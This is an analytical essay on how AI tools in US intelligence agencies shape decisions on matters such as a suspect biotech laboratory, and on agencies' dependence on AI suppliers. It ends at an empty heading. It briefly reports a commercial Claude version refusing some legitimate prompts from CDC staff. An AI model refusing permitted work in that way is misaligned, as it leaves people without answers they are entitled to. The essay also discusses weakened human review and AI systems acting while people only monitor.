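# How AI systems used by intelligence agencies could shape state decisions on biotechnology and surveillance

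## How intelligence reaches a decision, and what AI systems now do on the way

Intelligence agencies gather information that other states and groups try to keep secret, work out what it means, and pass the result to the people who run a government. Over the past decade, they have begun using AI systems in that work. Here, "AI system" means any software based on machine learning, from a program that picks out vehicles in satellite images to a language model, which learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise and draft in ordinary language. US intelligence chiefs who discuss these tools publicly insist that people still make the decisions. If they are right, can a system with no power to decide still shape what a state decides?

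Authority is the legal power to decide, and it belongs to the minister, adviser, commander or regulator who reads the intelligence and acts on it. An AI system can influence a decision without having this authority. Its influence is the difference its output makes to the decision when the underlying evidence stays the same. In principle, one could measure this by sending the same evidence through an agency twice, once with the system and once without, and comparing the official's decisions.

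An AI system can influence a decision in this sense without causing an error. A search tool that finds the one document that settles a case has a great deal of influence, and few people would object. An agency can also use a system every day without it having any influence, because officials would have done the same anyway. Nobody outside an agency can compare what officials did with what they would have done without the system, because the evidence is secret and a government's decision usually has several causes. The public record mostly lists the tasks that agencies have given to AI systems, so outsiders have to infer how each task affects decisions.

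In *AI and Expertise*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin defines intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them because they cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves. On this view, officials depended on other people's observations and interpretations long before AI. AI adds a further delegation, from the intelligence officer to software, and the official may not know that it took place.

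### Collecting and sorting

In a hypothetical case, a government learns of a new laboratory abroad, with large fermentation tanks and a guarded fence, and an official wants to know whether it is a vaccine plant or a weapons site. Depending on the answer, the government could impose sanctions, block equipment exports, demand an inspection or do nothing.

Agencies start by choosing where to point their satellites, whose calls to intercept and which people to recruit. AI systems already play a part in this. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the US spy satellites, has spent years on Sentient, a classified system that reportedly steers satellites towards activity it scores as significant, with little human input. Satellite pictures of night deliveries to the laboratory will exist only if Sentient sends a satellite over the loading bay at night. This choice changes the evidence itself,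 so it is not strictly influence, which takes the evidence as given. The consequence for the official may be just as large, and it is harder to trace because nobody can review pictures that were never taken.

Agencies then receive far more material than anyone can read, so something has to sort it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that the US Congress set up, addressed this in *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, part of its 2021 final report. It recommended that agencies put all available data through AI systems before it reaches an analyst, the intelligence officer who turns collected material into a judgement. Software would already have ranked, tagged or translated every piece of evidence the analyst saw.

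Some agencies have already moved considerably in that direction. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes a programme at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, that automates translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages. According to the article, this lets analysts triage millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant fraction. The article gives no error rates. If the laboratory's director rings a supplier about air filters, analysts may never play the recording unless the software matches his voice or the translation keeps the word that makes the call interesting.

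The main tool for imagery is Maven, which began as a Pentagon project in 2017. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) now runs a version for images and video. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, it directs analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" in near real time, so a model's threshold for "abnormal" determines whether anyone looks closely at lorries outside a laboratory. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told a conference in May 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), he also said there that the agency uses AI to sift a daily intake that he put in the millions.

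The practice is older than the current language models. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) describes a CIA system that alerted analysts outside working hours to developments that might matter. Secrecy rules kept the alerts from describing what had happened, so they could only notify analysts that there was something to come in and look at. Even a tool this crude determines which events analysts are called in to examine after hours.

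Bajak also gives the public example that comes closest to tracing an AI system's output all the way to a government's action. In 2019, in an operation called Sable Spear, the contractor Rhombus Power used AI to analyze unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking, mostly from the internet and the dark web. The operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysis alone. The officials who released these figures were promoting the operation, and "suspicious" is a loose test, so the longer list was not necessarily more accurate. The operation also used generative AI to write evidence summaries for possible criminal cases. US officials then shared the results with the authorities in Beijing and urged a crackdown.

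Less is publicly known about agencies outside the United States. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) mentions that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024, but does not describe the tasks. In a 2021 paper on AI ethics, GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, listed planned uses including mapping trafficking networks and detecting foreign disinformation. The paper does not show which AI tools GCHQ's analysts use today.

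### How accurate reports can add up to a shifted balance

A sorter can shift an analyst's judgement even when every report it selects is accurate and relevant. In an invented example, the agencies hold 20 relevant reports on the laboratory, of which 12 point towards weapons and eight towards vaccines. The sorter picks out 90% of the weapons group and 50% of the vaccine group, perhaps because many of the vaccine reports are health-ministry paperwork in a language that the software handles badly. The analyst therefore opens about 11 reports that point towards weapons (0.9 × 12 = 10.8) and four that point towards vaccines (0.5 × 8 = 4). The share pointing towards weapons rises from 60% of the relevant reports to 73% of those she opens.

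The general rule is simple if one thinks in odds. The odds in the analyst's pile equal the odds in the full collection multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. Here the true odds are 12 to 8, or 1.5; the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8; and the product is 2.7, which corresponds to 73%. With the same sorter and a different collection, the majority can change sides:

| Relevant reports (weapons / vaccines) | Average number the analyst sees | True share for weapons | Share in the analyst's pile |
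|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 8 | 10.8 / 4 | 60% | 73% |
| 10 / 10 | 9 / 5 | 50% | 64% |
| 8 / 12 | 7.2 / 6 | 40% | 55% |

Whenever the true share lies between about 36% and 50%, the evidence leans towards vaccines and the pile leans towards weapons.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. Engineers usually grade a sorter on precision, the share of its selections that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant items that it selects. In the example, precision is perfect and recall is 74% (14.8 of 20). A sorter with perfect precision that found 74% of each group would get the same grades, but it would show the analyst about 9 reports on one side and 6 on the other, which preserves the 60% share. Engineers can distinguish the two sorters only by measuring recall separately for each side of the question, which requires someone to have already labelled which side each report supports.

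Analysts weigh reports rather than just count them, and one well-placed source can outweigh a dozen others. Weighing does not remove the problem and can make it worse. Suppose an analyst starts from even odds and treats the reports as independent, with each one shifting her odds by a modest factor of 1.2. The full collection has four more reports pointing to weapons than away from them, which would bring her odds to about 2 to 1. The pile she reads has seven more, which brings them to about 3.6 to 1. Based on what she has read, she would be right to write a more confident sentence.

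A fair objection is that the example compares the sorter with a reader who sees everything, and no such reader exists. Without the software, an analyst might find 8 of the 20 reports, through keyword searches and habits that have their own biases. Sable Spear supports this objection, if its figures hold. For a given agency, the relevant comparison is between the sorter and what its analysts would find without it, and the sorter may well do better.

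Analysts have different biases, so a colleague who searches differently may find what the first analyst missed. A sorting tool shared by thousands of people applies the same bias to all their work. If two agencies use the same tool and reach the same view of the laboratory, their agreement will look like corroboration, but it may only mean that the tool led both to miss the same four reports. This is an inference from how widely these tools have spread, and no public study has measured the effect inside an agency.

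How much AI speeds up intelligence work also depends on the kind of source. The Cipher Brief article points out that imagery, intercepts and open sources suit AI because they are rich in data and easy to measure, whereas clandestine work with human sources is harder to speed up. This could be a problem for assessing the laboratory. Images show tanks and lorries, but a human source on the inside is most likely to know what the tanks are intended for, and that source's reporting arrives no faster than before.

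### Summaries, judgements and wording

The best-documented tool for condensing the material an analyst has collected is OSIRIS, a generative AI system that the CIA developed for open-source (public or commercially available) data. By May 2024, according to Bajak, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. It has a chatbot for follow-up questions and writes summaries with annotations, which matter because analysts need to trace claims to their sources. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". He also suggested treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

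Annotations are best at catching invented claims and less effective at catching omissions. A forty-page procurement file on the laboratory might list three large fermentation tanks and record, on page 31, that the health ministry bought identical tanks for a vaccine plant in another city. A summary that mentions the tanks but leaves out the health ministry's purchase would contain nothing false, and every sentence could carry a correct reference. The analyst would have to open the file to learn what is missing, although the summary was meant to save her from doing so.

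In 2024 Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, has since put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret government network, according to ExecutiveBiz, which cites a report by Federal News Network. What the agency's analysts ask it to do is not public.

Intelligence professionals disagree about how much an AI system could contribute to judgement, the step that follows reduction. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that the core of an analyst's work is sensemaking, which includes forming hypotheses, deciding between rival interpretations, assessing confidence, bringing out dissent and building consensus. Pfaff holds that AI cannot think, and notes that a language model's own answer, when prompted, is that it generates patterns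 and not new knowledge. That is weak evidence, because what a model writes about itself depends on how its makers trained it. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, has a better argument for caution. He compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent keeps stealing pieces and adding pieces from another box. For example, if the laboratory does make weapons, its owners will have planted paperwork about vaccines to mislead analysts.

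Whether or not a language model thinks, it can influence an analyst's work by changing what she has in front of her when she starts to write. The CIA intends to make such a change. On 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group that works on technology and national security. According to a Politico report reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), he said that "within the next couple of years" the CIA will have "AI co-workers built into all of the agency's analytic platforms". These co-workers will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards of analytic method, triage material and flag trends for people to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

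Ellis added that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is in tension with the first duty on the list, which concerns key judgements. These are the short statements at the head of an assessment, and they are the part a busy official is most likely to read, perhaps the only part. Much of the thinking in an assessment goes into their wording. "The laboratory's equipment is consistent with a weapons programme" commits an agency to very little, since the equipment is also consistent with making vaccines. "The laboratory probably supports a weapons programme" could start a sanctions process. Both sentences fit the same fifteen reports. An analyst who receives one of them as a draft is free to change any word of it. Whether she does depends partly on how much time she has and partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence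 against it.

The same tools will be applied to a growing body of reporting on technology. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis said the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology, which can cover semiconductors, cloud computing, and research and development abroad. An answer to a question about a foreign laboratory would draw on such reporting.

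### The CIA's first AI-generated report

Ellis also told his audience that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and that it had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. The second claim drew most of the attention, and some outlets strengthened it as they repeated it. Defense One and Government Executive wrote only that the agency used AI to generate a report. Politico called it the agency's first "autonomous" intelligence report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relies on Politico, called it "fully autonomous", and Semafor said AI wrote it with no human involvement. None of these accounts quotes Ellis as calling the report autonomous. According to Defense One, he used the word when he predicted that within a decade the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", with officers managing teams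 of agents, which are language models that use tools such as search to carry out multi-step tasks.

In the published accounts, Ellis does not say what the report was about. It is also not public who read it, what material went into it, whether an analyst reviewed it before it went out, or whether it counted as finished intelligence, the reviewed kind of assessment that agencies write for officials. "Intelligence report" could cover a digest of foreign newspapers on grain prices or a judgement on a suspected weapons site. An AI system that produced the digest would have had next to no influence on the state, while one that produced the weapons judgement might have had a great deal. The announcement is good evidence that the CIA wants to go in this direction, but it reveals very little about how far the agency has gone.

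It may not have been the first of its kind in the US government, although Semafor suggested it might be. Ten months earlier, Whitworth had described NGA products that were "100 percent machine-generated". In his account, reported in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, a standard frame around each product carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The frame also includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Whitworth said the labels were there so that military commanders, the defence secretary and the president could assess what they were looking at and ask more questions.

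Officials at the top of the US government have been reading machine-made intelligence since at least the middle of 2025. These products describe what an image shows, not what a foreign government intends. In the laboratory case, an official might learn from one that traffic at the north gate had doubled since March, but not why.

NGA's label is the most concrete measure any US agency has publicly described for showing AI's role, although the agency declined to publish the template or its full text. As Whitworth presented it, the label covers machine-generated products. It might not cover an assessment that a person wrote from material a machine had sorted. The official in the invented case could read an unlabeled page written entirely in an analyst's own words, even though the balance of the evidence behind it had moved from 60% to 73%.

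### Review, delivery and the official's choice

Before an assessment leaves an agency, colleagues and editors review it and other agencies comment on it. According to the Cipher Brief article, an analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources and for a manager to approve the text. The article says leaders should remove this delay by rethinking how they review products. Some practitioners want to go further. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI lets agencies replace the whole sequence from collection to delivery, whereas earlier reformers only wanted to update it. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, who come from the CIA's digital directorate, are more guarded in *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) and acknowledge that their concepts rely heavily on substantial advances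 in AI.

Speed matters because an assessment that arrives after the decision cannot inform it. But waiting gives someone who never saw the sorter's output, and who may remember the health ministry's other vaccine plant, a chance to object. Reviewers can correct only the errors they have some independent way of noticing, and they will have fewer ways to do so if their own searches run through the same system.

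The assessment then goes to the official. US intelligence agencies have long been expected to inform decisions, not recommend policy, and Russo, who writes on intelligence practice, cites guidance to that effect from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. AI systems may blur that line. The NSCAI commissioners expected them, in combination with human judgement, to "offer recommendations for different courses of action". The Cipher Brief article describes a hypothetical ambassador who uses the half hour before a meeting to ask a system for an updated picture of the threat and to test an assumption against other scenarios. The article says elements of this already exist, and gives the example of the 2026 US air campaign against Iran, in which AI combined targeting data in support of strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure shows how fast such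 systems can work, but choosing targets in a war already under way is a different task from advising an ambassador, and the article offers no documented case of AI doing the latter.

If systems of that kind do spread, the choice of which options to list becomes another way to influence decisions. For example, an official might ask what her government could do about the laboratory, and the system might list sanctions, an export block and a demand for inspection. She has full authority to decide, and she weighs the three and picks one. The list omitted an offer to fund a joint vaccine programme, which would put foreign scientists inside the building. She never rejected that option, and no record will show that she considered it. Human advisers also leave options out, but she can usually ask them who took part in the discussion and what they rejected.

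The CIA's leaders have given public assurances about who has the authority to decide. Ellis said the agency would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said on 30 June 2026 that good intelligence will always need good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow". Insurance Journal (2026) reported slightly different wording from the speech as delivered, with the same meaning. There is no reason to doubt that this is the policy, but it does not settle how much of the work a person must do before the decision counts as their own. The White House's AI directive of the same month, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), did not directly resolve that either, as Insurance Journal noted.

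In military targeting, authority has started to shift towards AI. Insurance Journal relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's revised principles envisage AI initiating an action while a person monitors it. Previously, a person took the first step. Neither Ellis nor Ratcliffe announced anything similar for intelligence analysis. Linda Weissgold, who ran analysis at the CIA until 2023, told Bajak she doubted that any president would ever accept the explanation that "the black box just told me so". She is probably right, but a president is unlikely to be given that explanation. A judgement skewed by an AI system that sorts intelligence still reaches the president with sources, reasons and an analyst who can defend every line.

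In response to the risks of moving quickly, Ratcliffe said the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". This is sensible when a tool crashes or invents a source, because somebody notices and complains, but nobody would know to complain about the four vaccine reports that never reached the analyst's screen.

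## How agencies come to depend on AI systems and their suppliers

An analyst who suspects that a sorter has hidden something about the laboratory can read the full collection herself only if it is small enough and the official can wait. Otherwise the agency depends on the system, meaning that it could not do the task well enough and in time without it.

An agency could depend entirely on a system that never influences its judgements, such as software that converts audio files. When a system does influence judgements, dependence makes that influence harder to measure and remove. An agency that cannot do the work without the system cannot compare the judgements it reaches with and without it. The agency will also probably keep using the system after beginning to distrust it.

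Agencies become dependent on AI systems and their suppliers when they collect more material than people could read, when staff stop practising a task, when a few companies own the models and the computers that run them, or when agencies learn what the technology can do from the companies that build it. In each case, the degree of dependence can be judged by how long the task would take, and how much worse the agency would do it, if the system disappeared tomorrow.

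Suppose an agency holds 400 recorded calls from the laboratory, in a language that three of its linguists speak, and each call takes 20 minutes to hear and summarise. Software flags 20 calls, and the linguists finish them in a little over two hours. Without the software, the 400 calls would take about 133 hours, or five and a half working days for each linguist. If the official is deciding in two weeks, the agency can manage without the software and may even do better, since the linguists will hear every call. If she is deciding in two days, the agency depends on the software, because the linguists could hear only 144 calls without it. They would have a 36% chance of hearing the call that matters if there is only one and they choose at random.

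### More material than people can read

The volume of data agencies collect probably creates the dependence on AI that is hardest to reverse. The then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it took in millions of items a day. If analysts spent 30 seconds on each of two million items, reviewing one day's intake would take about 16,700 hours, and the agency would need nearly 2,100 people doing this for eight hours every day.

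An agency can become dependent on AI software without anyone deciding that it should. It buys the software to clear a backlog. Once the backlog is gone, managers can justify another sensor or intercept programme, which they plan around what the software can handle. After several such expansions, the agency could not hire enough people to do the work without the software. This sequence is an inference from the incentives and is not documented for any one agency in the public record.

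Agencies collected more than they could read long before they had AI, and governments made decisions anyway. An agency that lost its AI sorting system could go back to reading a sample of what it collects. But the standard officials expect will have risen. Officials who have seen the results of an operation like Sable Spear may no longer accept the shorter list that human analysts would produce, even though it was the best available a few years earlier.

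Agencies cannot yet read some of the data they store. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes a practice called "Harvest Now Decrypt Later", in which intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere collect masses of encrypted data that quantum computers could eventually crack. If an agency became able to decrypt its archive, it would have years of messages to process at once. It would have no manual alternative to AI, because nobody would ever have done the job by hand.

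### Skills that fade

Some of the most direct evidence that people lose a skill when AI takes over part of it comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctors then used it on some days and not on others.

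The study compared how well the doctors did without help in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share of unaided examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The comparison is close to a withdrawal test on real professionals.

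The study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, so it cannot show that lost skill caused the drop. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with the system's help, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before they had the system. Since such systems usually raise detection, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed.

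Among intelligence staff, the closest match to the doctors is the imagery analyst who searches pictures in which software has already highlighted the lorries. The visual task is much the same, so it is reasonable to expect some loss of skill. The study provides much less evidence about skills such as weighing sources or arguing over a rival explanation, which take longer to learn and may take longer to forget.

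The problem could be worse in an agency for two reasons. First, doctors send tissue to a pathologist and soon learn whether they were right, so a hospital can notice a falling detection rate. An analyst who judged that the laboratory probably makes weapons may wait years for an answer, or never get one. Second, the Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the system arrived. Analysts who join the CIA after its planned AI co-workers arrive may never draft a key judgement unaided, and so would have no earlier skill to recover. Regular practice without the system would help, if managers allowed time for it.

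### Models that the state does not own

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz assessing the NSPM-11 directive. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the United States runs its national security agencies on "AI infrastructure it does not own", with computing built by cloud companies and models built by a few AI laboratories. The country is among the largest customers of a technology that, in his view, it cannot replicate and "cannot easily walk away from", though the Pentagon tried to stop using one supplier in 2026. Nguyen draws on experience and gives no count of systems or tasks.

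US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 the terms for these customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic kept two limits throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, but they existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the models.

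In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

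Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was therefore mostly about who sets the limits. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic said its limits came from knowing how its own models behave and fail, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

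On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the government shut it out of defence contracts. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its models without the limits. Using the Act would imply that Claude was essential to national security, even though the designation would imply that it was a danger.

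Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by early September.

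Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

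The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 procurement law to cover any supplier that can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deception or subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

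On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The request appeared to be pending in early December. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, although Lin has set aside the other designation.

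### Who went on using Claude

The Pentagon itself kept using Claude for a time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This account is second-hand but consistent with a six-month phase-out. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, which leaves open the possibility of other uses.

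Elsewhere in government, Lin found that some of the agencies that Anthropic had sued took no relevant action after Trump's order, or took only interim measures. An agency that took no action may have kept using Claude or may never have used it. Lin also noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive settings. None of this establishes whether the CIA, NSA or NGA was using Claude in any given month.

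The episode supports about half of Nguyen's argument. The Pentagon could leave one supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others. But the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to leave, and it was replacing one company's model with another's. Under the withdrawal test, losing Claude alone would disrupt an agency's work for months, while losing every commercial language model would mean that it might be unable to do some tasks at the same speed. Nguyen describes the government's policy of quickly bringing in several rivals so that no single company becomes a choke point. This protects an agency if one company leaves, but not if all the companies' models share a weakness.

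The two courts also considered how much control a supplier keeps over a model after delivery, which matters to any agency that buys one. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov once the Pentagon had deployed it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". An agency can either accept whatever the supplier's training has changed in an update, or keep an old version whose behavior its staff know and fall behind.

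A supplier's choices can affect users without anyone intending it. In a small incident in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice or negligence. But for a while, a company's general safety settings had determined which questions a health agency could put to the system. Staff could see the refusals, but an update that made the answers slightly more alarming or reassuring would be much harder to notice.

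### Learning about the technology from its makers

Even an agency that bought no AI models would need to know what the newest ones can do, because other states and criminals will use them. AI companies keep their most capable models in-house for some time before release, when their own researchers usually know the most about them.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, gave a clear example. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* recounts that the agencies did not name the affected systems. After assessing the risk with the companies, they concluded that it was not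 an "immediate and widespread threat".

In a separate notice that day, the NSA instead described the companies' discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing as a "significant threat", according to CBS News. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, a newer family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The two messages are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate. But readers outside the agencies had little information for judging the threat. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

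Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. Since then, the companies had consulted closely with officials on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the White House circulated this statement with one from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as part of a joint effort to calm the public. By then the price of Bitcoin had fallen sharply and cybersecurity shares had surged.

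So the public warning rested on what the companies had found and chosen to report, and the same companies helped judge how serious it was. The warning could still be right. The NSA employs its own cryptographers, and checking a mathematical weakness is generally much easier than discovering one. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step if they did not believe their own findings. Secrecy is also reasonable, because publishing the method would help attackers before defenders had time to act.

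The disclosures seem to have changed the speed of the policy more than its direction. An executive order of June 2026 had already required agencies to finish moving to post-quantum methods by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. In its new guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several encryption methods, but it had not previously approved any of them for national security systems.

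Outsiders could more easily check other work that Anthropic published in the same week. On 30 November the company described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the post-quantum standards. It had shared the results beforehand with the government and outside cryptographers, and it published them for others to examine. Independent experts could then say that the attack was not practical, so the public did not have to rely on the company or the NSA. Only a small circle of people can check the weaknesses behind the 2 December statement.

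If the companies had told the NSA nothing, the agency might have found the weaknesses itself or learned of them when an adversary used them. Nobody can say how long that would have taken, so the withdrawal test is hard to apply to knowledge. It would be even harder to apply in biology, because an agency would need access to a new model and perhaps months of laboratory work to learn whether the model could help the laboratory's staff design a pathogen, whereas a mathematician can check a proof on paper.

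The NSA is part of the Department of War. Twelve days before the statement, the department's technology chief had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk on television. Even after a government stops buying a company's models, it can still need the company's findings.

### The comparison with contractors and satellites

Agencies relied on outside companies long before they used language models. Contractors build spy satellites, maintain networks and supply many intelligence workers. An agency that lost its satellites would fail the withdrawal test badly, yet few people would conclude that satellite builders steer foreign policy. On this view, AI suppliers are one more set of contractors, and the government has ample means to discipline them. It shut Anthropic out of military work in the same year the company went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

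In the Anthropic dispute, the company tried to withhold two uses of its AI and lost the customer, which is good evidence against the claim that dependence gives suppliers control. The public record of that dispute and of the cryptography disclosures does not show any supplier using an agency's dependence to steer that agency's intelligence judgements.

The reply is less reassuring about influence, which can occur without anyone intending it. A second analyst can look at the same satellite picture and disagree with the first, but to challenge what a sorter or summariser selected, the analyst has to go back to material that, by assumption, nobody has time to read. Contract analysts are a closer comparison because they also select and interpret. But an agency can question them about what they left out, and they are less likely to all miss the same things than analysts who use the same sorter.

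Failures in sorting software are harder to notice than failures in satellites. When a satellite stops working, the agency can list the places it can no longer photograph and tell officials about the gap. To list what sorting software misses, the agency would have to pay people to read a sample of the material the software rejected, in every language and on every subject that matters. These readers would need to be good at the work the agency bought the software to avoid, and in most weeks they would find nothing worth reporting.

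## Why analysts and officials accept a machine's judgement

Someone who reads what sorting software rejected, and finds week after week that the software was right, will probably begin to read less carefully. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that in experiments with other kinds of automation, people over-relied more on systems that were always highly accurate than on systems whose accuracy varied. A good system may therefore attract more misplaced trust than a mediocre one, although it also makes fewer errors for people to accept.

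Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not alert them. If software mislabels a vaccine tank at the laboratory as weapons equipment, an analyst who repeats the label in her assessment makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she has the time and access to check what else the health ministry bought but doesn't, because the system flagged nothing about those purchases. If she lacks the time or access, the problem is dependence on the system, and better habits of mind would not help her.

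People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they reject an algorithm's output in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. In 2003, over-reliance on automation contributed to two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute those accidents to a mix of human and machine failures, including faults in the system for telling friend from enemy and a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

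### Two experiments with aircraft

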